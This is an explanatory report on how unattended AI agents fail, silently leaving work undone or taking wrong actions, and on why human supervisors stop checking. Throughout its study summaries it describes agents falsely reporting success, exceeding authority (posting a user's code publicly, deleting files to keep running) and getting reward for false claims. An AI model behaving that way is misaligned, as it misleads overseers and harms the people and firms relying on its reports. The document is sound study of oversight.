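# Silent inaction and wrong action in unattended AI agents, and their effect on human oversight

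## Failing by doing nothing and failing by doing the wrong thing

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as email, databases and payment systems and choosing each step based on the last. The agent is unattended when nobody watches those steps. A person sets the task, leaves, and comes back to a report or finished work. Firms run agents this way because watching every step would use up the time the agent saves. The person who used to do the work now supervises the agent and has to decide how much of its work to check.

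Unattended agents fail in two broad ways. An agent can leave required work undone, often with no sign that anything is missing, or it can do something incorrect, harmful or outside its authority. One hypothesis is that silent inaction is common and usually does little harm, so users get used to it, stop checking, and then miss a rarer and more harmful wrong action.

### One invoice agent, four bad nights

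Suppose a firm has an agent that processes supplier invoices every night. It reads the emailed invoices, matches each against the purchase order and the record of goods received, posts the matching ones to the ledger, pays what is due, and leaves a summary for the accounts clerk to read in the morning. Similar products are on sale. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes an agent that monitors a mailbox, extracts data from PDF invoices, looks up the vendor, drafts a purchase invoice, and asks for help when it cannot identify the vendor. A person must approve its drafts before they are posted, whereas the agent in this example posts and pays invoices itself.

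On Monday a supplier sends its invoice as a web link instead of an attachment. The agent skips the email, and the summary lists only what the agent processed. Microsoft's Payables Agent, for example, does not process emails without a PDF attachment and skips any with more than ten attachments. Microsoft also advises firms to attend to the mailbox only from within Business Central, its accounting software, so a clerk who follows this advice may have little reason to open the inbox and see the skipped email.

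An agent might post an invoice, get back the status "submitted", and write "posted" in its summary even though the ledger never recorded the entry. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a set of tests for general-purpose agents, includes a task with this trap. The agent must match six supplier invoices line by line, and its first posting returns "submitted", but only the ledger status and journal entries show whether the posting went through.

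On Wednesday the agent confuses two suppliers with nearly the same name and pays €14,000 to the wrong one, and the summary lists the payment like any other.

On Thursday the purchase-order database returns an error. The agent stops and messages the clerk, naming the database and the 17 invoices it has not started.

### Action and signal

These failures differ in whether the agent did something wrong or left something undone, and in whether the user got a signal. People often confuse these two distinctions. Inaction can be easier to notice than action, even though it sounds quieter. The clerk knew about Thursday's stop at once, while Wednesday's payment looked like every other line in the summary.

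| | The user gets a signal | The user gets no signal |
|---|---|---|
| Required work left undone | The agent stops and lists the invoices it has not processed | The agent skips an invoice, or reports one as posted when the ledger has no entry |
| Something wrong done | The agent pays the wrong supplier, and the summary flags a mismatch in the bank details | The agent pays the wrong supplier, and the summary lists a routine payment |

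*Silent inaction* is an agent's failure to do required work without any signal to the user that the work is missing. The skipped invoice and the false report are both examples, but the false report is harder to catch. The clerk could find the skipped invoice by counting emails against lines in the summary. The false report adds the missing line, so the count matches and the clerk has to open the ledger to see the problem. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success, a claim of completion that the state of the system contradicts. Language models judging the agents' work also missed it, because they took a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished.

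A *wrong action* is something an agent does that is incorrect, harmful or outside what the user authorised, whether or not it gives a signal. An agent can take a wrong action and still deliver good work. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave agents small budgets to buy data, and point out that an agent can value a company correctly after paying twice for the same filing. A client who reads only the valuation will not notice the duplicate payment, and once it settles, revising the answer does not bring the money back.

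A *silent defect* is an error in the delivered work that passes the visible checks. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes an agent that received only half the rows of a table, with no error message. It added up those rows correctly and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750.

A user is much more likely to learn of a failure if the agent itself received an error. In tests by Kaynar and colleagues, agents mostly reported the problem honestly when a tool denied access outright. When a tool returned plausible but partial data, more than a third of runs ended in a wrong answer stated as fact. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found more strongly that the rate at which agents asserted values they did not have depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response explicitly indicated the failure. The clerk got Thursday's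 helpful message partly because the database returned an error. If it had returned only half its records, the agent might have carried on and posted the wrong things.

*AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on finding and completing employees' outstanding tasks in a simulated company, and found examples of most of these failures. One agent merged two invoice requests, asked which rule applied, and sent nothing, which is inaction with a signal. Another changed nothing and cited one of its own old replies as proof that it had done the task. Another shared a document with one person instead of the three external contacts who should have had it. The researchers graded each attempt by comparing the workspace before and after, instead of relying on the agent's account, which is nearly all that the clerk with a morning summary has.

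The firm can undo some of these failures more easily than others. It can pay Monday's invoice a week late, perhaps with a fee, but it has to get Wednesday's €14,000 back from somebody else. Suppliers will write to complain about a missing payment, though only after it is late, and they may not report being paid twice.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) sorted complaints on Reddit into 23 kinds of failure, including stopping before the task is done, reporting actions never taken, working outside the task, and taking consequential steps without asking. When 73 experienced users then rated written scenarios, the failures they rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind, and they were judging scenarios, so the result reflects users' expectations rather than which failures they miss in practice.

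### Whose error it is

In human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, "omission" and "commission" refer to errors that people make, not to an agent's inaction and wrong actions. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka used the terms for two kinds of error that computerised aids lead people to make, and her volunteers made both in a simulated flight task. A person makes an *omission error* by failing to notice or respond to a problem because the automation did not point it out, and a *commission error* by following or approving a wrong automated instruction or proposal.

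The same misdirected payment can involve either kind of error by the clerk. If the agent queues the €14,000 payment, approving it is a commission error, whereas if the agent pays on its own, failing to notice is an omission error. Requiring a person to approve every payment gives the clerk a chance to catch a wrong one, but changes the clerk's likely error from omission to commission. It doesn't help with the skipped invoice, because the clerk receives nothing to approve.

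*Complacency* means monitoring automation less than an appropriate standard requires, so that its failures are noticed late or not at all. A clerk who checks one payment in twenty because the risk justifies no more will miss some errors but isn't complacent. *Automation bias* means relying on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing other information, as when the clerk sees a green "matched" tick and doesn't open the purchase order.

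In research on alarms, *reliance* means taking an alarm's silence as evidence that all is well, and *compliance* means responding to an alarm as though it were true. A clerk who assumes there are no errors because no error message has appeared is relying on the alarm in this sense. A *heartbeat signal* is meant to help such a clerk. The system sends a message when it completes its work, and an alarm goes off if no message has come by a set time.

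### The hypothesis as four claims

The hypothesis needs four claims to be true, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the next.

1. Most failures are quiet. Counting them is awkward, because users can report only what they noticed. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, the kinds of failure that participants found easier to notice also tended to be the kinds that more of them had met. Researchers who inspect the results directly avoid this problem but still have to decide what to count. The agents that Chen and colleagues at Microsoft tested stopped openly more often than they claimed unfinished work as done, but they also overlooked many tasks altogether.

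2. Quiet failures lead users to check less, or to check the wrong thing. Testing this takes a comparison between users who meet quiet failures and users who meet loud ones or none. A drop in checking over time is not enough, since people may also ease off with an agent that never fails.

3. Reduced checking lets wrong actions through. This holds only where the abandoned check would have caught something. A clerk who used to read the summary every morning and now reads it on Fridays has lost nothing as far as the misdirected payment goes.

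4. The resulting loss exceeds the effort saved. If it does not, then checking less was the right decision.

Checking a payment is worth the cost when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the payment is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check catches a wrong payment, *L* is the loss that catching it prevents, and *c* is the cost of the check. Suppose one payment in 5,000 is wrong, a check catches half of the wrong ones, and catching one saves the firm €14,000. Checking then saves an average of €1.40 per payment, which covers a little under three minutes of a clerk's time at €30 an hour. A slower check costs more than it saves. If the clerk reads only the summary, *d* is close to zero, so even a quick check is not worth its cost for this kind of error.

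A competing prediction is that users who notice failures check more. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI and heard support for both predictions. One said that catching an AI citing a made-up article "snapped me out of it" and prompted more careful verification. Another described examining a system's work only at first: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." These are recollections from a small group, and the interviews did not establish whether the renewed care lasts.

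The two predictions conflict less than they seem to. If the clerk never notices a skipped invoice, that night looks the same as one with no errors, and both count as successes. For failures that stay hidden, the second claim is therefore about the effect of apparent success, and the quiet failures contribute only by making the agent's record look better than it is. The predictions differ on quiet failures that are discovered later, such as when a supplier chases an unpaid bill. The clerk might then check everything more carefully, or might conclude that this agent's mistakes are harmless, start counting emails, and stop looking at bank details.

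### Why supervising automation is hard

People supervise automation badly even when they aren't complacent. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial process control and flight decks, attributes this to the work that designers leave for the operator. They automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, including monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. The operator therefore has to check the work of a system that the plant installed because it does the job better than the operator.

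Citing vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens. Alarms can replace this watching, but then someone has to notice when an alarm breaks, and operators do not monitor equipment effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down readings without noticing what they are. And when a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, using more factors, the operator cannot verify those decisions as they are made and can judge only whether they look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

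The half-hour limit carries over poorly to the invoice clerk, who reads a finished summary rather than watching a dial, but the other points carry over better. A clerk ticking through forty lines of payments is keeping something very like Bainbridge's log, and a payment to a supplier with a familiar-looking name looks acceptable. Bainbridge also observed that an experienced operator who has only monitored for a long time may have become inexperienced by the time a person has to take over. A clerk who has not matched an invoice by hand for a year is in a similar position.

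A controller that keeps correcting for a growing problem can also "camouflage" it, in Bainbridge's word, until it is beyond control. She concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously", and that they should shut down automatically where this is simple and causes little loss. An invoice run can be stopped with little loss, unlike an aircraft, which is why Thursday was the best of the clerk's four nights. But she also warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, since they would stop trusting it. She cited a study by Ephrath in which performance got worse with computer aid, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

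## How often agents stall and how often they act wrongly

"Most failures are quiet" can mean that agents rarely tell the user when they fail, or that they mostly fail by leaving work undone, and the hypothesis requires both. Studies from 2026 show that agents often fail without telling anyone, but they provide much weaker evidence that agents usually fail by not acting.

### What users complain about

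Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They drew up a first list of failure categories from 120 posts, used a language model to look for any they had missed, and ended with 23 categories. An automatic classifier then searched the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. The researchers counted only failures in how the agent carried out a delegated task, so they left out service outages and cases where the agent wasn't capable of solving the problem.

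Idle execution, in which an agent keeps running without making progress, was the largest category, at 15.4% of the failures. Breaking an explicit instruction was second (13.0%), and departing from the expected procedure, such as a plan the user had accepted, was third (11.5%). The table sorts the categories that matter most for the hypothesis.

| Complaint | Share of complaints | Work undone or wrong action? | Does the user get a signal? |
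|---|---|---|---|
| The agent runs on without progress | 15.4% | Undone, at a cost in time and money | Not during the run, but no result arrives |
| It falsely reports what it did | 10.3% | Usually undone, sometimes wrong | A false one |
| It acts outside the task | 7.5% | Wrong | Only if the report mentions it |
| It stops before the task is complete | 4.5% | Undone | Yes if it hands the work back, no if it announces completion |
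| It takes a consequential step without asking | 4.2% | Wrong | None beforehand, sometimes one afterwards |
| It asks for permission it doesn't need | 1.2% | Undone | Yes |

Only the needless request for permission fits clearly into one of the four cells. Idle execution fits worst. In one scenario that the researchers wrote from Reddit reports, a user returns after 20 minutes to find the agent still "thinking" and no files changed, and later gets a message that the day's usage allowance has run out. If an invoice agent did this overnight, it would be silent for hours, but the clerk would find no summary in the morning and know something was wrong. Early stopping can be much harder to notice. In another scenario, the agent announces that it has finished moving a website to a mobile app, and the user discovers that features are missing only by running the app.

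Idle execution, early stopping and false reports make up 30% of the complaints, compared with 12% for acting outside the task and taking consequential steps without asking. Whether this supports the hypothesis depends on whether broken instructions and abandoned procedures count as inaction or wrong action. An agent told to run the tests before deploying can break that instruction by skipping the tests, which is an omission, or by deploying a faulty program, which is a wrong action. If most of these complaints count as wrong actions, wrong actions make up as much as 36% of the total and exceed inaction.

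### The missing denominator

We can't calculate a failure rate from Reddit posts because they don't show how many tasks agents attempted. The 15.4% figure is only the share of complaints that concerned idle execution. Dividing the 4,367 posts by the whole collection doesn't give a failure rate either, since a post may be a tutorial or a product announcement instead of an account of a task.

Even apart from the missing denominator, the shares are an unreliable guide to which failures are more common, because users almost certainly don't notice and report every kind equally often. Suppose the invoice agent skips 100 invoices in a year and pays 20 to the wrong supplier. If the firm notices 10% of the skipped invoices and 80% of the wrong payments, it will have 10 skipped invoices and 16 wrong payments to complain about. Wrong payments would then look more common in a count of complaints, even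 though the agent skipped invoices five times as often.

Unnoticed failures are missing altogether, and the classifier also misses some failures, though this gap is smaller. The researchers set it to avoid false alarms, and in their validation sample it found on average about two-thirds of the failures that human readers had marked.

People's memories are also an unreliable guide to how often agents fail. Before showing their 73 survey participants any scenarios, Mittal and colleagues asked them each to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific failure of the relevant kind, and together they covered 14 of the 23 categories. Each participant then read about five categories and said whether they had met that failure before. For every category, at least one person had. Of the 16 people asked about agents that flatter or apologise too much, 13 had met one,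 though none of the 73 had mentioned it unprompted.

How often people recalled a category had no detectable correlation with how often they recognised it (−0.06). The Reddit shares had no detectable correlation with recognition either (0.03). A firm that asks its clerk how the agent has been doing will therefore get an incomplete answer, even about failures the clerk noticed at the time.

### Severity and experience

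In the survey, more severe failures tended to seem harder to notice, with a fairly strong correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories. Participants gave bypassing a security control an average severity of 4.24 out of 5, and stopping early 2.35.

The low score for early stopping fits the idea that inaction does little harm. But participants placed false reports of completed work among the failures that are both serious and hard to notice, so an agent that stops halfway becomes a serious problem for users, not just a nuisance, when it reports that it has finished.

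People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less severe than people who only thought it plausible. They also rated it about half a point easier to notice and were 0.87 points more willing to delegate similar work again. This might look like users getting used to failures, as the hypothesis predicts.

There are other explanations. The survey asked people with experience to rate the most recent failure they had experienced, and asked everyone else to imagine one, so the two groups were not rating the same thing. People with experience could only rate failures they had noticed, which would make experienced failures look easier to notice. The researchers also recruited people who use agents often, so the sample may have missed people who gave up on agents after a failure such as a wiped database.

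### What the logs of coding sessions add

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs of 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents, so its data don't depend on anyone's memory. A language model picked out episodes where the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass discarded nearly half of these because the conversation didn't support them, leaving 16,118 episodes.

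The agent misreported its own work in 22.58% of these episodes, typically by claiming success too soon. It violated a constraint set by the developer in 38.33% and went beyond the request in 10.20%. These categories could overlap. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of failures per developer message fell, but false reports made up a growing share of failures.

These logs contain every message, so they provide a denominator for a failure rate. But a failure is counted only if the developer objected, so the count misses problems that developers quietly fixed or never noticed. The categories are also hard to compare with Mittal and colleagues' list, because none of the categories used for the logs covers an agent that keeps running without progress, the most common complaint on Reddit.

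Only 11 of the 16,118 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, but the developers in these episodes were present and often discovered a false claim in the next exchange. In 91% of the cases where the log showed a problem being resolved, the developer had to object first. Tang and colleagues warn that this protection is unlikely to last as agents do more work in the background.

### When researchers check the result

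Researchers can avoid depending on users by inspecting the result themselves and comparing it with the agent's report.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reports on 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, of which 1,730 failed. The agent claimed success in 36% of the failures, and in 44% it admitted failure or handed the customer over to a person. The rest were ambiguous.

The average combines very different rates. Agents falsely claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but only 3% of failed telecom tasks. In the telecom tests, the simulated customer could also check the state of the service, so a false claim would have been easy to expose. The study can't show that this caused the difference, because telecom was the only domain where the customer could check. For the invoice clerk, the nearest equivalent to that customer is a supplier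 chasing an unpaid bill.

The same paper reports false success in 75.8% of failures on a second set of tasks, which involved apps for email, shopping and payments. The models tested date from the time of GPT-4o, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents. It also excludes 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped partway and recorded no outcome. These runs are the clearest cases of silent inaction, though a heartbeat signal would catch them.

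Two studies of agents controlling robots report very different rates of false success claims. In *RUIBench* (2026), Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed attempts and Codex in 70.9%. A separate model recognised most of these claims as false from only the final camera images, which the agents had already received, so the evidence of failure was often available to them. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents falsely claimed success in 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of failed attempts, depending on the configuration. *CodeActionBench* instructed agents to finish by stating whether they had succeeded, including when they couldn't proceed, which may have made failure easier to admit. Some runs also hit a budget limit before the agent made any claim, which lowers the share of false claims but doesn't show that the agents were more honest.

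In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), 35 of 45 failures by coding agents ended with a final report, and all 35 reports stated that the agent had verified every requirement. In three of these cases, the agent had seen a discrepancy and blamed it on something outside its own work. The sample is small, but it suggests that the word "verified" in an agent's summary is weak evidence that the work meets its requirements.

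The form of the task also affects how often agents fail silently. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents working on computer-aided design claimed to be done on 153 of 156 attempts, and 22 attempts were silent failures. When agents had to measure the result before making a claim, silent failures fell to 5 of 156. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that coding agents failed silently in 170 of 1,030 runs (16.5%) on security-focused tasks, producing insecure code that passed its tests.

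Training may be one reason agents falsely claim success. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes a practice task in which an agent tries to deliver some audio clips before it has permission, and the tool refuses. In one recorded attempt the agent apologised, and in another it claimed to have delivered the clips. In both attempts it later got permission and delivered them properly. The automatic check covered only the final state, so both attempts received full reward despite the false claim. A model that practises on enough checks like this loses no reward by claiming success early, but this single case doesn't show how many commercial models learned from such checks.

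### Quiet failures in which the agent did something

The closest match to the invoice agent is ThinkingBox, a test environment built largely at Microsoft. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) used it to test models on 507 business tasks, such as refunds, hotel bookings, insurance claims and requests for IT access. Each model attempted every task 20 times, and the researchers checked whether the database ended in the one correct state. Claude Opus 5 did best, succeeding on 66.5% of attempts. It got 241 tasks right all 20 times and 106 tasks wrong all 20 times.

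The researchers then reviewed 79,853 failed attempts by twelve models. In 84.86% of them, the agent ended with a message that said the work was done and asked no question. In 80.88%, it had also called a tool that changes records, so a reviewer who checked only for such a message and such a call would have missed about four in five failures.

Most of these failures were quiet, but few were pure inaction. On average across models, 2.9% of failures were classed as cases where the agent looked up what it needed but never made the required change, and 10.3% were classed as wrong updates. The two were about equally common in the bank's IT support, but wrong updates were roughly eight times as common in car insurance.

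Those two categories cover a small part of the total because the researchers classified a failure as "tool usage" whenever an agent met a tool error and didn't recover from it. This category made up 79.9% of failures and includes both inaction and wrong action. In one example, an employee with read-only access to an application was due an upgrade, but the tool returned an error because he "already has access", and the agent never recovered from the error.

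Among the failed attempts, 43.30% left an effect in the final database that shouldn't have been there (such as a duplicate record), 25.36% lacked one that should have been there, and 77.61% had a wrong value somewhere. These categories overlap, and a wrong value may come from a bad update or from one the agent never made. On this evidence, an agent that fails at office work has usually made wrong or incomplete changes.

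On 477 of the 507 tasks, the researchers graded only the records and not the final message, so the 84.86% may include runs that ended cleanly but in which the agent told the user that the work had failed. The figure also pools all the failures, so weak models count for more than strong ones because they fail more often.

Agents also take wrong actions on the way to a correct result. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks from 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, and ran them 6,864 times with different models and settings. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of all runs and in 19.1% of the runs where they completed the task. In one task, the agent had permission to read a forum for help with a programming error, but it posted the user's sensitive code there and then reported the correct fix.

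Agents in this study overstepped more than twice as often as they failed to finish, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis assumes. But the paper goes too far in concluding that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one overstep. The researchers built every task around a known way of overstepping and added pressures that might provoke it, so the rate could be far lower in ordinary work. The study may also have missed some oversteps, since the researchers counted only the ones they had specified in advance.

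Stalling also depended heavily on the model. Three of the four models completed about 95% of their tasks. The fourth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, reached the 35-step limit in 22% of its runs at high reasoning effort, mostly without finishing, because it kept exploring its surroundings. A firm that changed only its invoice agent's model could therefore see a different pattern of failure.

Wrong actions are often as hard to notice as inaction. An audit in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found 65 unsafe actions by agents on long tasks, none of them required by the task. The agents took 97% of these actions without acknowledging any risk, and 75% were irreversible. Many came late in a run, when an agent running out of space deleted files to keep going. The run then ended without an error, so nothing showed that the files had been deleted.

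### How a run that produced nothing can count as a success

Many unattended agents run on a schedule. A scheduler starts the program at a set time and typically records a success if it ends without an error. The scheduler does not check whether the program produced what it should have. If somebody renames the mailbox folder that the invoice agent searches, the search may come back empty instead of raising an error. The agent then finds no invoices, writes a short summary and ends normally. The log shows the same success as it would on a night when no invoices had arrived.

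*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal assistant with about 40 scheduled jobs. The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days, while the automatic checks showed nothing wrong. In one, a component looked for a file in three places, but on the live system the file was in a fourth. The component switched to a fallback mode for five days, and a related feature never ran. The component logged the fallback, but nobody read the log. In addition, 67 of the automatic checks had been running empty commands for months, so they could not fail.

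A language model can also invent content when its source material is missing. In another of Wu's incidents, a bug saved a web error page where the assistant expected its source material. The model read the error text and wrote an analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The assistant sent the analysis out as a routine digest, an error that a heartbeat signal would not have caught.

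People found about 70% of the failures by looking at the output. Wu's cases show how long a silent failure can last in a system with thousands of automated tests. They can't show that most failures are silent, because Wu included only silent failures that someone had discovered.

### Where failures are usually quiet

The evidence is strongest for work where the agent decides when it has finished and nobody else sees the result straight away. That describes the business tasks in ThinkingBox, the coding tasks in *Finding the Right Fit*, and most overnight office work. The evidence is weakest where another party can check immediately, as in the telecom conversations, where agents admitted 79% of their failures. None of these studies tracks a scheduled agent in an ordinary firm and counts every failure, silent or not, so any rate for the invoice clerk is still a guess.

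The idea that quiet failures are mostly inaction has much less support. The Reddit complaints can be classified as either inaction or wrong action, and in ThinkingBox unwanted changes were more common than missing ones.

Quiet failures can be rare even when they make up a large share of all failures. In the customer-service conversations, agents falsely claimed success in 616 of 9,876 runs, or about one in sixteen.

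## How users decide whether to keep checking

If an agent falsely claims success in one run out of sixteen, as in the customer-service tests, a user who checks every run finds no false claim in the other fifteen. A user who then stops checking may be careless, or may have correctly judged that checking isn't worth the effort. To tell which, we need to know how much a check is worth.

### A threshold for checking

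As with the €14,000 payment, a check is worth making when *p* × *d* × *L* exceeds its cost, *k*. Here *p* is the chance of a wrong action, *d* is the chance that a check finds the error, and *L* is the loss avoided. So checking is worthwhile when *p* is above *k*/(*d* × *L*).

Suppose an American firm uses the same kind of invoice agent. A clerk can check each payment against the purchase order and the supplier's bank details. Each check costs $2 of the clerk's time, and checking catches 80% of wrong payments. The clerk believes that catching a wrong payment saves $500. The threshold is 2/(0.8 × 500) = 0.005, so checking saves more than it costs if more than one payment in 200 is wrong.

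The clerk doesn't know what share of payments are wrong and has to learn this from the checks. Suppose the clerk starts with a Beta(1,19) prior, which works like having already seen one wrong payment and 19 correct ones. The expected share of wrong payments is then 5%. Each clean check adds one correct payment, so after *n* clean checks the expected share is 1/(20 + *n*).

| Clean checks so far | Believed rate of wrong payments | Expected saving from the next check if *L* is $500 | The same if *L* is $10,000 |
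|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | $20.00 | $400.00 |
| 20 | 2.5% | $10.00 | $200.00 |
| 80 | 1% | $4.00 | $80.00 |
| 180 | 0.5% | $2.00 | $40.00 |
| 181 | 0.498% | $1.99 | $39.80 |

After 181 clean checks, the expected saving drops below $2 and the clerk stops. At forty payments a night, this happens on the fifth night.

Suppose the true error rate is one payment in 1,000. The chance that 181 payments in a row are correct is 0.999 to the power of 181, so about 83% of clerks reach the stopping point without seeing a wrong payment. A clerk who catches one before then needs 381 checks in total, because the mean becomes 2/(20 + *n*).

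This calculation treats every clean check as a correct payment, although checks miss one wrong payment in five. A clerk who allowed for the misses would stop after about 226 clean checks instead of 181, which makes little difference.

The clerk is right to stop checking only if *L*, the real cost of a wrong payment, is below $2,500. Each check costs $2 and saves an average of 40 cents if *L* is $500, or $8 if *L* is $10,000.

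On the fifth night, the clerk who makes this mistake still believes that about one payment in 200 goes to the wrong supplier, which is five times the true rate. The mistake is entirely in *L*. A clerk who knew that *L* was $10,000 would need 3,981 clean checks to reach the threshold, or about 100 nights of checking every payment.

Quiet failures can affect this decision if they lead users to underestimate what other failures cost. Suppose the firm has discovered 20 failures: 19 skipped invoices that cost $25 each in late fees, and one misdirected payment that cost $10,000. The average failure cost about $524. But checking bank details finds only misdirected payments, so the relevant cost for deciding whether to check them is $10,000. A clerk who multiplies the rate of misdirected payments by the average cost of all failures will undervalue the check by a factor of about 19.

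### How much evidence is enough to stop

The rule above includes only the benefit of catching an error, but a check also helps the clerk decide whether to keep checking. After 181 clean checks, the clerk still has a lot to learn, because by the clerk's own estimate there is a 37% chance that the true error rate is above the threshold.

Lijo (2026) sets a stricter standard in *Counting the Bandages*, a mathematical treatment of the time that AI saves. Users should be 95% confident that the error rate is below the threshold before they stop checking. The number of clean audits this requires is about three divided by the threshold. In Lijo's example, an error that gets through takes ten hours to fix, the threshold is 0.85%, and the user needs 352 clean audits. The invoice clerk would need 598.

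That standard is expensive when little is at stake. If *L* is $500 and one payment in 1,000 is wrong, the clerk's extra 417 checks would cost $834 and save about $167.

Still, Lijo's model gives a reason to err towards checking. In the example, a user who believes the AI makes a tenth as many errors as it does spends about 12 minutes less on each task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once somebody has dealt with the extra errors. A user who believes it makes ten times as many errors as it does loses only about 7 minutes. The figures depend on how quickly a longer search turns up an error, but however that search works, overtrust never leads to more checking or fewer missed errors in the model.

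Lijo also had an AI reviewer check briefs drafted by an AI. When told that the drafter erred a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The reviewer's prompt stated the costs of checking and of missed errors, so the result is weak evidence about people, who usually have to guess both.

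The reviewer tended to check everything or almost nothing, switching near the point where checking was no longer worthwhile. The clerk in the worked example does the same, checking every payment up to the 181st and none afterwards. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents another mathematical model with abrupt switches. In it, a small change in the ability of the worker or the AI can make the worker stop checking the work they delegate. So a modest improvement in an agent could end checking altogether, even though the agent still makes some errors.

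People probably cut back on checking more gradually. The users Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed adjusted their oversight to the perceived stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Stakes, time and confidence correspond roughly to *L*, *k* and *p*, so these users were doing something like the calculation. But some of them realised only later that their oversight had slipped, which a model of deliberate choice can't explain.

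The value of a check also depends on when it happens. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) studied agents on tasks where an early mistake spoils the later steps, so the user has to find it and redo the work from there. The 48 participants finished 13.54% faster when they confirmed the agent's progress at intervals chosen by a model than when they checked only at the end, and 39 of them preferred the intervals. Checking every step would be too often, and one person in an earlier study of eight users would "rather do it myself".

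All these models need a standard for how much checking is enough, and researchers who study monitoring in simulated cockpits disagree about what it should be.

### Learning from checks that find nothing

The clerk in the worked example gives equal weight to every past check. People who learn about a risk from their own experience tend to behave as though rare events were rarer than they are.

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students choices between gambles. Half read a description of the odds. The others learned the odds by clicking two buttons as often as they liked to see sample outcomes, then chose one button to play for money. One choice closely resembled deciding whether to spend effort on a check. Students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss was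 slightly better on average, and 64% of the students who read the odds chose it, compared with only 28% of those who learned by clicking. Only 25 students in each group faced this choice, but the results for the other five choices also fit the prediction that people who learn from experience underweight rare events.

Much of this came from small samples. Students clicked a median of 15 times before choosing, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds predicted. When the rare outcome was bad, students who had seen it less often than expected chose the risky option 92% of the time, compared with 50% for the other students. The problem is worse for the clerk, because five in six clerks never see a wrong payment. These clerks would underestimate the danger of a rarer and larger loss even if they were unbiased.

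People also neglect rare events when they choose repeatedly and get feedback each time, so small samples at the start are not the whole explanation. Hertwig and colleagues recount that when Barron and Erev had people choose repeatedly between a certain $3 and an 80% chance of $4, 63% chose the gamble, compared with 20% in an older study that only described the odds.

In *Click Or Skip* (Roth, Wänke and Erev, 2016), 48 participants decided in each of 100 rounds whether to check a product before accepting it. Skipping the check earned 2 points in 90% of rounds and lost 11 in the rest. Checking deducted 1 point but cancelled the large loss, so participants who checked either gained 1 point or lost 1. Checking was better on average (0.8 points a round against 0.7), but participants had to discover this for themselves.

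In the first round, 71% of participants checked. By the third round only 23% did, and the average over all 100 rounds was 41%. Participants checked too little even though those who skipped the check still saw what it would have earned them, feedback that a clerk who skips a check does not get.

Roth and colleagues explain this with a model in which people recall a few past rounds, nine at most, and do whatever worked better in those. If the clerk recalls nine past checks and one payment in 1,000 is wrong, the chance that any of those checks found an error is below 1%.

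The sharp fall after the first round also suggests that warnings wear off. Erev reviews this research in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* and concludes that people at first overreact to a described risk, but that feedback leads most of them to behave as if "it won't happen to me". If a firm warns its clerk about misdirected payments, the clerk may check carefully for only a few nights.

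This evidence calls for caution, partly because the stakes in *Click Or Skip* were tiny. Someone who never checked would have given up about five cents on average over the whole session. Participants may not have cared, but if they had been indifferent, they would have checked about half the time, and they checked significantly less than that. The rounds also came seconds apart, but Roth and colleagues cite a study that found the same neglect of rare events when people made one choice a day.

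It is also unclear whether people give rare events too little weight or follow some other rule with the same result. In *Note on "Small Feedback-based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-based Decisions"*, Blavatsky showed that a simple rule based on comparing relative probabilities fits Barron and Erev's data surprisingly well. This dispute matters little for the clerk. Skipping the checks turns out better on 999 payments in 1,000, so someone who prefers whatever usually turns out better will also skip them.

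A bigger limitation is that "rare" events in these experiments usually have a 10% or 20% chance of occurring. Applying the results to something that happens once in 1,000 payments is an extrapolation, although people seem unlikely to pay more attention to an event they almost never encounter.

### When checking stops, learning stops

Once the clerk stops checking, they lose their main source of evidence about the agent. Their estimate of the rate stays at about one in 200 even if an update makes the agent worse.

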